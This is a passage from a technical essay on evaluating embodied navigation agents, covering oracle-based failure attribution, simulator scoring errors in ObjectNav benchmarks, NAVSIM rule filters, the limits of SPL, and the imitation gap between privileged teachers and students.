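| Mem2Ego | 85.83% | 83.64% | 89.71% | 96.69% |

CanTest is supposed to blame a capability only if replacing its output with the expected one has already turned the failure into a success, so making the same replacement again should work every time. Across all three agents, it worked in about 88% of cases. In the rest, the agent still failed after the blamed error was corrected. The CanTest paper nevertheless concludes that the expected outputs are reliable and accurate.

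Randomness could explain some of this. An agent that uses a language model may act differently when it receives the same input twice. Huang and colleagues measured this effect by replaying failed runs from a chosen step, both with a correction and with no change. Between 1.0% and 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded with no change, depending on the system and the task. On the set of mathematics problems where the rate was 42.1%, corrections raised it only to 49.4%, which could be due to chance. For another system, which answered multiple-choice questions, corrections raised the rate from 1.0% to 47.2%, so they clearly helped.

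Chen and colleagues don't report rerunning the failed runs unchanged. This matters for the attribution as well as the repairs, because CanTest may try many corrections on each run. If an unchanged rerun has a 5% chance of succeeding, then 20 ineffective corrections have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. CanTest would attribute the failure to the part changed by the first successful correction.

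Randomness probably doesn't explain everything. ApexNav uses a language model only before a run, to list objects that look like the target and rooms where the target is likely to be. During the run it relies on object detectors, an image-matching model and a path planner, which normally give the same output for the same input. Its repairs should therefore be the most repeatable, but its overall repair rate is 87%, the same as MGDM's and slightly below Mem2Ego's 89%.

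Another possibility is that the repairs replaced the capability's outputs throughout the run, not just at the blamed step. RAM misses many objects, so giving an agent RAM's labels at every step could hide objects the agent had recognised by itself. This would fit the lower repair rates for perception and memory, the two capabilities whose expected outputs come from RAM. CanTest may also have sometimes blamed an error without confirming that the correction worked.

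Chen and colleagues suggest that errors in perception, memory and planning are harder to repair because they spread to later decisions. That could explain why correcting an error fails, but not why CanTest identified that error as the cause of the agent's failure.

Even repair rates of 100% would be weak evidence that the oracles are accurate, because the failures were selected using the oracles' own corrections. Suppose perception errors cause 100 failures, and RAM correctly labels the crucial object in only 50 of them. CanTest's corrections save those 50 runs, so it attributes those failures to perception. In the other 50, RAM's wrong label doesn't help, so CanTest attributes the failure to something else or leaves the run out. The repair rate for perception is then close to 100%, although RAM was wrong in half of the failures that perception caused.

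In the decision column, the replacement is the agent's own planned action, so a high repair rate shows that the agent should have kept to its plan, not that an outside source of truth is accurate.

A tester could check the attribution independently by planting errors. For example, they could take a successful run, change the label "towel" to "curtain" at step 10 and confirm that the robot now fails. The tester then knows the cause and can count how often CanTest finds it.

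### When the expert's route hides a perception error

CanTest found the right cause in the towel example because the perception error came before the planning error. But suppose it also checks the robot's plan at step 5, before the robot reaches the bathroom door. The robot doesn't know where the towel is, so it plans to walk down the hall and look into each room. The expert knows, so its route turns into the bathroom and ends at the towel. The routes are far apart, so CanTest records a planning error.

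If CanTest now gives the robot the expert's route at step 5, the robot goes straight to the towel and succeeds. The earliest failure-inducing error is therefore the planning error at step 5. But the robot would also have succeeded with its own plan if it had recognised the towel when it passed the door.

Blaming the earliest error prevents this mistake only if the perception error comes before any plan that differs much from the expert's. In an unfamiliar building, an agent's plans usually differ from the start. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which ApexNav searched for a toilet. At step 26, neither side looked more promising, so it headed for the nearest unexplored area, and found the toilet at step 156. An expert with the full map would have planned a different route from the beginning.

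How often this happens depends on how long a correction lasts, which Chen and colleagues don't specify. The correction will nearly always work if the agent follows the expert's route to the end. If the agent instead makes a new plan at the next step, it makes only one good move and may then go back to what it was doing.

Correcting one label may have too little effect, because ApexNav combines what it sees over several images so that a single mistake doesn't mislead it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent had already identified a couch in two images, and labelling it a bed in the third made no difference. Similarly, if the agent had misread the towel in every image, correcting one label might make no difference, and CanTest would then not attribute the failure to perception.

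With random instructions, planning accounted for just under a quarter of each of the three agents' failures. The share may be this low because the expert's route seldom hides other errors, or because CanTest ignores all but the largest differences between routes.

For some perception errors, the tester can avoid the problem by using the simulator's records, without rerunning anything. Zhang and colleagues sorted ApexNav's failures by what happened in the run, and one category covers runs in which the robot passes the target but doesn't recognise it. The towel run would belong in that category whatever the robot had planned at step 5. Such failures were rare for ApexNav and mostly involved small or ambiguous objects, such as plants and pictures.

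Another option is to ignore errors that the agent recovers from. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, studied a robot that moves around a simulated home and handles objects. It failed 81 of 100 runs. For each failure, they looked for the earliest uncorrected error that prevented the robot from finishing. An error didn't count if the robot completed the affected part of the task within its next three replanning attempts. Codex, an AI coding agent, suggested the causes, and people checked them. Three reviewers agreed unanimously on 26 of 30 failures.

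Under this rule, a plan isn't an error just because it differs from the expert's. But a person has to judge whether an error prevented success, whereas CanTest tests this directly.

Knowing the cause of a failure may not show how to fix the agent. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), researchers labelled each failed run with its earliest decisive error before checking which changes to the agent had helped. The labels gave only partial information about which change would work.

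### Thresholds and ties

The size of difference that counts as an error can determine which capability CanTest identifies as the cause of a failure. With a strict threshold for planning, the robot's plan at step 5 counts as an error, so CanTest attributes the failure to planning. If the threshold is more lenient, the same plan in the same run doesn't count as an error, and CanTest attributes the failure to perception at step 10.

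Like the perception oracle, the other three oracles have no stated threshold. Chen and colleagues mention thresholds only when they propose calibrating them with human help in future work. Until then, a tester could repeat the attribution with several thresholds and report how often the capability blamed for the failure changes.

They also give no rule for ties. Suppose the robot labels the towel "curtain" at step 10 and, in the same step, plans a route past the bathroom. Correcting either the label or the plan would save the run. The method is supposed to blame exactly one capability, but their formula selects the earliest time step, which is the same for both errors.

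Such ties are probably common, because an error in one part of the agent often causes an error in the next part immediately. A natural solution is to blame the tied part that comes first in the order the agent processes information: perception, memory, planning, then decision. In this example, the tester would blame perception.

### Removing privileged information from a whole benchmark

Researchers can also use substitution to measure how much a capability matters on average. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated robot that shares household tasks with a simulated human. A language model planned both agents' actions. At first, the robot's skills, such as picking up an object, used privileged information from the simulator, which also gave the robot a correct description of the objects and furniture found so far.

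The researchers then replaced the skills with neural networks. Finally, they replaced the description with one built from colour and depth images.

| Skills | Source of the description | Tasks completed | Average simulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Simulator | 73% | 3,295 |
| Learned | Simulator | 57% | 6,495 |
| Learned | Camera images | 30% | 12,491 |

Losing the privileged skills reduced the success rate by 16 percentage points, and losing the privileged description reduced it by another 27. The language model had trouble correcting mistakes in the description, such as a shelf labelled as a table or a living-room table listed as being in the bedroom.

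The 27 points apply only to a robot with learned skills, because Chang and colleagues didn't test the camera-based description with privileged ones. The effect could be larger or smaller with privileged skills. For example, a robot that drops the cup fails whether or not it also confuses the shelf with the table.

These averages don't show what caused any single failure. With learned skills, the robot failed 43% of the tasks even when it had a correct description, so when it fails a task with the camera-based description, it might have failed anyway. To find out whether perception was the cause, a tester has to rerun the same task with the correct description.

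Another comparison by Chang and colleagues bears on whether searching should count as a planning error. When one language model planned for both the robot and the human, it completed 74% of tasks whether or not it knew every object's location in advance. Knowing the locations cut the average from 2,298 steps to 1,347. In this benchmark, searching makes a plan slower than an all-knowing expert's but no more likely to fail. That might not hold in CanTest's navigation tests if their step limits are tighter.

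Testers can connect average effects to individual failures by running every version of the agent from the same starting states. Wang and colleagues did this as they added improvements to their robot one at a time, raising its success rate from 19% to 47% over the same 100 starting states. The largest gain, from 29% to 40%, came from checking whether the robot was standing in a good place to reach the object and moving it if not. Because the starting states match, testers can list the failed runs that each improvement fixed and compare them with the causes people had assigned. They also have to update the list of causes after each improvement. As the robot made fewer planning and navigation errors, it got further into its tasks, where it dropped objects or misplaced them.

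## How often is the simulator's own verdict wrong?

Every method of tracing a failure to its cause starts from the simulator's verdict that the agent failed. In ObjectNav, researchers who rechecked failed runs by hand found that this verdict was wrong in 6% to 27% of them, because the agent had reached a suitable object. For the best current agents, the share may be more than half.

In nearly all the known errors, the simulator fails a run that a person would pass. Barr and colleagues would call such a verdict incomplete. But most of the audits looked only at failed runs, so they could not have found runs that the simulator wrongly passed.

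### How the simulator reaches a verdict

Evaluation software doesn't usually test Batra and colleagues' conditions for success from scratch at the end of each run. Instead, developers compute a list of accepted viewpoints for each labelled object in advance, and the software measures the walking distance from the agent to the nearest one. The *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* paper describes how its developers made their lists:

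1. Lay a grid of candidate points around the object.
2. Discard points that are outdoors, have no walkable floor beneath them or lie more than 1 m from the box that encloses the object.
3. Move each remaining point to the nearest walkable position, and discard it if that position is on a small isolated patch, such as a tabletop or a bed.
4. Place the agent at each point, facing the object, and discard the point if the object fills less than 0.1% of the image.

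Under the rules of the 2022 Habitat challenge, an agent succeeds if it stops within 0.1 m of any viewpoint on the list. The viewpoints already meet the requirement to be within a metre of the object, so the 0.1 m is only a tolerance, and a tight one for an agent that moves 0.25 m at a time.

This check doesn't use the agent's last camera image. If the list omits a suitable place to stop, an agent that stops there fails.

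The simulator's verdict can be wrong when an object has no label. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to find a television and stopped in front of one that nobody had labelled. The nearest labelled television was 11.3 m away, and the agent would have had to walk 17.96 m to reach an accepted viewpoint.

A labelled object can also lack viewpoints on the side the agent approaches from. In another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the agent stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view, but the accepted viewpoints were on the other sides of the island. The nearest was a 1.61 m walk away.

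Faults in the walkable surface can stop an agent from reaching its goal. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) mentions an agent that could not climb a staircase because the walkable strip on the stairs was too narrow. Opus 5.5 had a similar problem while following a written instruction. It reached the open door of the correct room, then spent more than 130 actions stuck at the threshold while the interface reported every forward step as executed.

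In the worst case, the walkable surface is in separate pieces and no path connects the agent to any accepted viewpoint. The geodesic distance is then infinite and no agent can pass. When a defect in this surface causes a failure, the verdict is accurate because the agent did not arrive, but it isn't evidence about the agent's ability.

A missing label can also make oracle substitution give the wrong diagnosis. Suppose an agent stops at an unlabelled television and the simulator marks the run as a failure. The expert planner's data doesn't include that television, so its route leads to a labelled one in another room. If the tester replaces the agent's plan with the expert's, the run passes, and the method attributes a labelling error to the agent's planning.

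### What people found when they rechecked failures

Ramrakhya and colleagues carried out one of the larger audits, checking by hand 592 failed runs of an agent that searched for six kinds of object in HM3D buildings. In 27% of these runs, the agent had reached the right kind of object but the object had no label. This was the most common cause of failure, ahead of failing to change floors (21%) and not going to an object in view (20%). Faults in the walkable surface caused another 9%. The agent's official success rate was 70.4%, and counting the runs that reached unlabelled objects as successes would raise it to about 78%.

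HSSD-200 similarly examined a random sample of 100 failures, also in HM3D buildings. Only six came from missing labels. In another eight, the agent found the object but stopped a few centimetres too far away. Whether those eight count as mistakes by the agent depends on how much the 0.1 m tolerance matters.

*TriHelper* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rechecked only the failures in which the agent seemed to have gone to the wrong object. The simulator had misjudged 110 of 286 such failures for the TriHelper agent and 112 of 339 for L3MVN, the earlier agent it builds on. Correcting the verdicts raised TriHelper's success rate from 56.5% to 62.0% and L3MVN's from 50.4% to 56.1%.

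Zhang and colleagues sorted ApexNav's failures without rechecking the simulator's verdicts in the same way. They call a run a false positive if the agent stops near an object it has detected but the simulator reports a failure, and they take this to mean that the agent found the wrong object. False positives made up more than 11% of outcomes on each of three test sets. But the paper also names unlabelled objects as a major cause of failure, without giving a number. If an agent sent to find a television stops in front of an unlabelled one, the run counts as a false positive, so some of the false positives were probably correct runs.

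Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, inspected 1,000 runs, both successes and failures, in five buildings from Gibson, an older collection of scans. They judged 880 of the runs to be successes. The scoring algorithm had marked 21 of those as failures, which they attributed to its strict success criterion. They don't mention any runs that the algorithm passed but people would have failed.

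### Why the rates differ

In one audit, 27% of the failures the simulator reported were wrong verdicts, and in another, 6% were. Much of the difference comes from dividing by the number of failures, which depends on everything else the agent gets wrong. An agent that rarely finds anything will rarely stop at an unlabelled object, and its many real failures will make wrong verdicts a smaller share of the total.

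A better measure for comparing audits is the share of correct runs that the simulator rejected, which we can calculate from the published figures. For PIRLNav, the simulator recorded 592 failures, but 27% of them, or about 160 runs, were correct. The agent passed about 1,408 of the 2,000 test episodes, so it was correct in about 1,568. The simulator therefore rejected about 10% of the correct runs.

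| Agent | Buildings | Wrong verdicts among the failures checked | Share of correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRLNav | HM3D, first release of labels | 27% of 592 | 10% |
| L3MVN | HM3D, first release | 112 of 339 (wrong-object failures only) | 10% |
| TriHelper | HM3D, first release | 110 of 286 (wrong-object failures only) | 9% |
| Agent trained on HSSD-200 | HM3D, larger test set | 6 of 100 | 6% |
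| Wang, Sun and colleagues' agent | Gibson | 21 of about 141 | 2% |

The three audits that used the first release of HM3D's labels now agree closely on how often the simulator's verdict is wrong, although two research groups did the checking and the agents work in different ways. This suggests that the rate depends mostly on the test set.

The HSSD-200 figure is lower, but with a sample of 100 failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. The buildings were also different. That test used 36 buildings, the same number as in the second release of HM3D's labels, while the first release has 20 for validation.

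The Gibson figure is clearly lower. Five robotics researchers practised on other buildings and then tried the Gibson task. Their success rate under the automatic rule was 98%, so the simulator can have rejected no more than about 2% of their runs, which is consistent with the audit.

The figures also depend on what each auditor counted as a wrong verdict. The table leaves out PIRLNav's walkable-surface faults and the eight HSSD-200 runs that ended slightly too far away. Including those eight runs would more than double the HSSD-200 figure. ApexNav also reports that some Matterport3D buildings have black holes where the scan has no depth data, which spoil the agent's map and can leave the agent stuck. None of the five audits in the table covers those buildings.

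### Frontier models and the human tester

Zhou and colleagues tested fourteen general-purpose models, without training them for navigation, on 100 episodes from each of three ObjectNav test sets: HM3D v1 and v2, which use the first and second releases of the labels, and MP3D, which uses Matterport3D buildings. The models received images from one colour camera and could move, turn, tilt the camera or stop. Their instructions were to stop only when they could see the target and were standing right next to it. The instructions didn't mention accepted viewpoints.

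For each test set, one volunteer with no research background did the same 100 episodes through the same interface. The volunteers believed they had succeeded in more than 95% of them. The simulator's figure depended heavily on the tolerance around the viewpoints:

| Test set | Within 0.1 m | Within 0.25 m | Within 1 m | Within 1 m, or target in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D v1 | 43% | 79% | 85% | 97% |
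| HM3D v2 | 55% | 77% | 89% | 93% |
| MP3D | 29% | 64% | 71% | 85% |

Under the original 0.1 m rule, a person who almost always believed they had found the object would have failed more than half of the HM3D v1 episodes. Zhou and colleagues used a 1 m tolerance for their own results. This is generous in one respect, since an agent can pass while standing 1 m from a viewpoint that is 1 m from the object. But the agent that stopped 17.96 m from the nearest accepted viewpoint would fail under any reasonable tolerance.

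The last column, visibility-adjusted success, also credits a run if the agent stopped more than 1 m from an accepted viewpoint but the target appeared in at least one of the last three images it received. A separate copy of Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the target was visible. It saw the object's name and the images, but not the map, the labels, the distance or which model had produced the run. It answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and only "yes" earned credit. It screened 953 stops and answered "yes" for 699, "no" for 129 and "unsure" for 125.

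The adjustment raised the volunteer's and Opus 5.5's scores by 12 points each on HM3D v1, but by only 4 points each on HM3D v2. This is consistent with HM3D v2 having fewer labelling faults.

The adjustment also changed how the volunteer ranked against the models. On MP3D, the volunteer scored 71% under the 1 m rule, ahead of the best model, Opus 5.5, at 69%. With the adjustment, the volunteer scored 85%, behind GPT-6-Astra (89%), Opus 5.5 (88%) and GPT-6.1-Sol (86%). These gaps are too small to establish an order from 100 episodes, but they show that whether people or models appear better can depend on the success rule.

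Zhou and colleagues then examined all 63 of Opus 5.5's ObjectNav failures under the 1 m rule:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The target was in view | 39 |
| The search was unfinished | 16 |
| The agent chose the wrong target | 5 |
| The goal was unreachable | 2 |
| The object's category was open to dispute | 1 |

If all 39 verdicts were wrong, the simulator's verdict would have been wrong in 62% of the failures. The true figure is probably lower. Zhou and colleagues caution that seeing the target doesn't establish a successful approach. An agent that sees a television across a large room and stops there hasn't done what the instructions asked.

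The weaker models' scores suggest that this happened fairly often. If missing labels and viewpoints were the only reason scores rose, the adjustment should help stronger models more, because they find more objects and so run into more of these faults. On MP3D, however, GPT-5.6-Luna, the lowest-scoring model, gained 25 points (from 41% to 66%), while Opus 5.5 gained 19. Some of Luna's extra credit was probably for stopping too early.

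A language model also did the reviewing, and no person independently checked its work. The figure of 39 came from an audit that replayed the runs and compared them with the labelled objects. The simpler test, based on the last three images, credited 35 of the same 63 failures. The two totals are similar, but both methods relied on AI models.

Opus 5.5 was judging its own runs, though it didn't know which ones they were, so the judge may have shared the agent's mistakes. There is no sign in the totals that this favored Opus 5.5, which gained 35 points across the three test sets while GPT-6-Astra gained 40. People would still need to check a sample to rule it out.

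Each human result comes from one volunteer, so the results don't show how much people vary. On MP3D, the volunteer claimed more than 95% but had an adjusted score of 85%. The volunteer may have been overconfident, or the judging model may have answered "unsure" about objects that the volunteer recognised.

Similar doubts arise when an agent explores a building and answers a multiple-choice question about it. Opus 5.5 gave 19 answers that didn't match the reference. The review found that in seven of these cases the answer was defensible or the question ambiguous, and in another the answer options were corrupted. Zhou and colleagues say the seven cases need further review and don't prove that the reference answers are wrong.

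### Better agents have a larger share of wrong verdicts

Suppose the simulator rejects 10% of correct runs, as it did in the three audits on HM3D v1, and never passes an incorrect one. Three agents each attempt 1,000 episodes.

| Runs that are really correct | Correct runs rejected | Real failures | Failures reported | Share of reported failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 500 | 550 | 9% |
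| 900 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 980 | 98 | 20 | 118 | 83% |

In general, if *T* is the agent's true success rate and *q* is the share of correct runs that the simulator rejects, the share of wrong verdicts among the reported failures is:

*qT* / (1 − *T* + *qT*)

As *T* approaches 1, the real failures disappear and the share approaches 100%, however small *q* is. The same fault rate that hardly mattered for the first agent accounts for most of the third agent's failures.

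The reported scores also understate progress. Between the second and third agents, real failures fall by 80%, from 100 to 20, but reported failures fall by only 38%, from 190 to 118. No agent can score above 90%, so a developer who sees several agents level off near that figure might conclude that further progress on the task is hard.

TriHelper shows a mild form of this effect. It went to the wrong object less often than L3MVN did, but the number of misjudged runs hardly changed (110 against 112), so their share of the wrong-object failures rose from 33% to 38%. The effect is larger in Zhou and colleagues' results, where 48 of GPT-5.6-Luna's 138 failures (35%) and 35 of Opus 5.5's 63 (56%) passed the visibility test across the three test sets.

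In 2023, a developer could learn a lot about an agent by reading a random sample of its failures, but with an agent as good as Opus 5.5, the developer first needs to find out which of the reported failures are real.

### Reducing the number of wrong verdicts

The most direct remedy is to correct the labels and add the missing viewpoints. Each correction fixes the verdict for every agent that later stops in the same place. Developers don't have to search whole buildings for the faults, because if several agents independently stop at the same rejected spot, there is a good chance that it has an unlabelled object, and one person can check it in a few seconds.

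Correcting the labels changes the benchmark, so new scores aren't comparable with old ones unless someone rescores the old runs. This is easy if researchers have saved each agent's final position, because the evaluator can measure the distance to the new viewpoints without running the agent again.

A looser tolerance needs no new labels and helps with missing viewpoints, but not with missing objects. Visibility-adjusted success helps with both, but it credits some agents that stopped too early. The ordinary score is probably too low and the adjusted score may be too high, so reporting both gives a rough range, which is 69% to 88% for Opus 5.5 on MP3D. A stricter visibility test could narrow this range by also requiring the object to be nearby. A tester can estimate the object's distance from the simulator's depth image where the agent stopped.

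Driving researchers have also compared the agent with a person who faced the same situation. The NAVSIM benchmark takes an agent's planned path for the next few seconds, simulates the drive and checks it against rules about collisions, staying on the road and comfort. In its first version, the other vehicles follow their recorded movements and can't react to the agent. A car may hit the agent from behind, so the score ignores collisions that weren't the agent's fault.

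The second version, which *MORE* (2026) credits to Cao and colleagues in 2025, adds rules about traffic lights, driving direction and keeping to the lane. It also drops a penalty if the human driver in the original recording broke the same rule. *CLOVER* (2026) gives the formula for each rule *m*, where a score of 0 is a violation and 1 is full compliance:

filterₘ(agent, human) = 1 if *m*(human) = 0, and *m*(agent) otherwise

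Suppose a van blocks the lane and the recorded driver drives well off-centre for several seconds to get past it. The driver scores 0 for lane keeping, so NAVSIM's filter changes the score of an agent that does the same from 0 to 1. *MomADv2* (2026) explains that the filter is meant to reduce false penalties from labelling errors and from manoeuvres that the situation requires. NAVSIM also switches off the lane-keeping rule at intersections, where lane-centre labels may be unreliable, according to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026).

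The filter can excuse too many violations. If the recorded driver ran a red light, the agent can run it too without a penalty. If the driver left the lane to avoid a van, an agent that drifts out of the lane on the other side for no reason is also excused. The filter can also excuse too few violations, because it applies only when the driver's score is exactly 0. A driver who scores ½ on the driving direction rule doesn't trigger it.

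The first evaluation code for the second version didn't apply the filter consistently, and the official leaderboard later adopted a fix. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks results from the older code with an asterisk.

This formula wouldn't work for ObjectNav without changes. NAVSIM scores an agent on many rules, so waiving one leaves the others in place. ObjectNav has only one verdict, so waiving it would count every agent as successful in any episode that the human tester failed. Evaluators could instead set those episodes aside until someone has inspected them.

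With Zhou and colleagues' 1 m rule, this would flag 55 of the 300 episodes. In 30 of them, the volunteer found the target according to the visibility test, so those are the best ones to inspect first. The other 25 may include episodes that are just hard, and dropping them without checking would make the benchmark easier as well as more accurate.

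## When is an all-knowing expert the wrong standard?

Even if every label in a building is correct, an expert planner's route can be an unfair standard for an agent that has never been there. The agent will probably enter a room or two that the planner's route skips, even if it searches sensibly, and an oracle that compares the two routes counts those rooms as mistakes.

A success predicate doesn't have this problem, because it ignores the route.

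### A perfect search can score 0.42

Suppose an agent stands at a junction of four dead-end corridors of equal length. A towel is equally likely to be at the end of any one of them, and the agent can see it only from that end. The agent's best strategy is to try the corridors one at a time without repeating any, which always finds the towel.

The expert walks the length of one corridor. The agent does too if its first guess is right, but each wrong guess adds a walk to the end and back. Finding the towel in the *j*th corridor therefore takes 2*j* − 1 corridor lengths, and SPL divides the expert's distance by the agent's:

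| Corridor where the agent finds the towel | Corridor lengths walked | SPL of the run |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 0.33 |
| Third | 5 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 7 | 0.14 |

The average is 0.42. For *k* corridors it is:

expected SPL = (1/*k*) · Σ 1/(2*j* − 1), with *j* running from 1 to *k*

This gives 0.67 for two corridors and 0.25 for eight. A developer who sees a success rate of 100% and an SPL of 0.42 might spend weeks trying to improve a search that can't be improved. Single-run scores are even less informative, because the same search gets 1 or 0.14 depending on where the towel is.

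The search is usually easier in real homes, where the agent can look through open doors and use the fact that some rooms are more likely than others to hold the object. Suppose one of the four corridors leads to a bathroom that holds the towel 70% of the time, and the other three have a 10% chance each. An agent that tries the bathroom first has an expected SPL of 0.77, so knowing where people keep towels does raise SPL. But the highest possible score still depends on the building, and testers rarely know what it is, so an SPL of 0.5 in one building could be a better result than 0.7 in another.

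Averaging over many runs removes most of the luck, but SPL can still be higher for an agent that walks further on average. Suppose the towel has a 20% chance of being in a 2 m corridor and an 80% chance of being in a 10 m corridor. An agent that tries the short corridor first walks 11.6 m on average and has an expected SPL of 0.77. An agent that tries the long corridor first walks 12.4 m on average but has an expected SPL of 0.82. The second agent sometimes makes a 20 m detour before reaching a towel that was 2 m away, but a detour of any length can lower a run's SPL by at most 1.

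Researchers still score searches this way. In *OdorSpaces* (2026), an agent has to find the source of a smell up to 9 m away, and the main score, SPL, compares the agent's path with the shortest route to the source. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls SPL a key metric.

### Comparing plans in an unexplored building

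Oracles that compare the agent's whole route with the expert's can be harsher than SPL. Suppose two 6 m corridors lead in opposite directions from a junction. The agent plans to try the left one first, but the towel is at the end of the right one. The agent's planned route and the expert's start together and end 12 m apart, so the average gap between them is 6 m. With the usual 3 m threshold, nDTW is e⁻², or about 0.14.

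The planning oracle that Chen and colleagues use would record this as an error of 0.86, although they describe the task as navigation in "unknown environments". If the towel had been on the left, the same plan would have had an error of 0.

An oracle that checks each action has the same problem. Every step into the wrong corridor takes the agent further from the towel, so the expected action is to turn round at once, but the agent can't know the corridor is wrong until it reaches the end.

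How much the expert's knowledge of the map matters depends on the instruction. An agent told to "turn left at the wooden desk and stop by the kettle" has much of the information the expert gets from the map, so a large departure from the expert's route is probably a mistake. An agent told to "walk to the mirror in the bathroom" isn't given the bathroom's location, so it may leave the expert's route while searching for it.

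### The imitation gap

The theory of this mismatch comes from research on imitation learning, in which a student agent learns to copy a teacher's actions. The teacher is often a planner with privileged information, because it can easily produce any number of examples. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) asked what the student learns when it can't see what the teacher sees. They call the difference between the teacher's and the student's behaviour the imitation gap.

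The simplest example is 1D-Lighthouse. An agent starts in the middle of a row of squares numbered from −*N* to *N*. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent can see only *i* squares in each direction. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. A good student would walk one way until it saw the end of the row, then turn back if the goal wasn't there.

A student that copies the teacher doesn't learn to do this. In the middle of the row, the teacher goes left in half of the examples and right in the other half, and the student can't see anything that tells the two cases apart. The student therefore matches the teacher most closely by choosing left or right at random at every step. It wanders until an end comes into view, and then heads directly for the goal.

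The copying student wanders, taking (*N* − *i*)² steps on average to see an end, while the good search takes *N* − *i*. In both cases, the goal is then *N* steps away on average. With *N* = 10 and *i* = 1, the copying student takes 91 steps on average, the good search takes 19 and the teacher takes 10.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general version of this result:

π_student(*o*) = E[π_teacher(*S*) | *f*(*S*) = *o*]

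Here *S* is the full situation, *f*(*S*) is the part the student can observe, and *o* is a particular observation. The formula means that the student's probability of taking an action is the average of the teacher's probabilities over all situations that look the same to the student.

Learning this average can leave a student worse off than learning by trial and error. In another of their examples, a student chooses between four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the student can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2 each. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student can't tell those three doors apart, so it learns to pick one of them at random, for an average reward of −0.67. It never learns the code because the teacher never uses it.

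Weihs and colleagues also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. When the agent received the coordinates of its goal, the two methods did about equally well (76.7% success for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning). When the agent had to find an object, imitation succeeded in only 13.6% of runs and reinforcement learning in 31.6%. The theory predicts this pattern, since the teacher's biggest advantage is knowing where the object is. However, the two tasks used different simulators, so other differences may have contributed.

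An experiment with a two-dimensional version of the lighthouse varied how far the teacher could see. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher's view matched their own, and did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. The largest differences in view didn't always produce the worst students.

### Teachers that use less of what they know

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that an all-knowing expert never demonstrates how to gather information. Its example has two doors, one hiding gold, with a reward of 10, and the other a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger first, for a penalty of 1. The expert knows where the gold is, so it never listens. A student that copies the expert opens a door at random and loses 45 on average. If listening always reveals the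 tiger, an agent that listens first scores 9, ignoring a small discount for delay.

The demonstrations show that the expert likes gold and avoids tigers, but not how large the penalty for listening is. If the penalty were 60 instead of 1, an agent that had to open a door would do better to guess. Vuorio and colleagues therefore have the designer supply a prior, an initial estimate of the penalty for exploring. Their method infers the other rewards from the demonstrations, then computes the behaviour with the best expected result given what the agent still doesn't know.

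A tester needs a similar estimate to judge a robot's search. Whether the robot should look behind a door before walking past depends on how long the look takes. The tester can't work this out from the expert's route, because the expert already knows what is behind the door and never looks.

*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) keeps the privileged teacher but limits how it uses its knowledge. Its method, LEAP, trains a small language model to do household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. A larger model, GPT-4o, corrects the student's failed attempts. It knows where the objects are and what the best actions would be, but it is instructed not to reveal this. In one example, the student has to find a phone and searches the drawers one by one. The teacher knows the phone is on a desk and advises the student to try the desks first, since people often leave phones there.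 The student can apply this advice in other homes.

The researchers wrote five versions of the teacher's instructions, each allowing it to use more of the hidden information. The student succeeded in 65.7% of new games before any corrections. One round of corrections had very different effects depending on the teacher:

| Teacher's use of hidden information | Student's success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
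| Least | 73.1% |
| Intermediate | 91.0% |
| Most | 5.2% |

The teacher that used the most information chose correct actions, but it based them on information the student could not access. Its student did far worse than a student that received no corrections.

Choudhury and Sodhi express the trade-off as a lower limit on the performance of the best student from *N* rounds of training:

*J*(π)/*T* ≥ *J*(πᴱ)/*T* − *H* · (ε + γ)

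*J*/*T* is average performance per step, π is the student and πᴱ the teacher. ε measures how far the teacher's actions are from those of the best policy that has only the student's information. *H* reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake, and γ is the learning error left after *N* rounds. More hidden information improves the teacher's performance but usually increases ε, and beyond some point the loss from a larger ε is greater than the gain from a better teacher.

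LEAP relies on a language model to follow an instruction not to reveal hidden information. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) is instead designed to remove that information before the teacher can use it. One network encodes the teacher's view of each moment as a list of numbers, and another encodes the student's view. Training pushes the two lists for the same moment to match, so facts that only the teacher can see tend to drop out. The teacher learns to act from its list by reinforcement learning, and the student then uses the same policy with its own list.

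One of their tests, Corners, is very close to the corridor example. The agent starts in the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and has to reach one of the four corners. Only the teacher's observations include the correct corner. A student that copied an ordinary teacher succeeded in 24% of runs, about what it would get by going to one corner and never trying another. With RAIL, the student succeeded in every run.

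To test whether the teacher's list still contained the answer, the researchers trained a network to read the correct corner from it. The network was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The method depends on preventing the teacher's rewards from changing the encoders. When the rewards were allowed to change them, the student's success rate fell to 28%.

The successful student would still score poorly against an all-knowing expert. The nearest corner is 4 moves from the centre (diagonal moves count as one), and each further corner takes 8 more. The best search therefore takes 4, 12, 20 or 28 moves, depending on how many corners it visits, while the expert always takes 4. The ratio of the expert's moves to the search's averages 0.42, the same as with four corridors.

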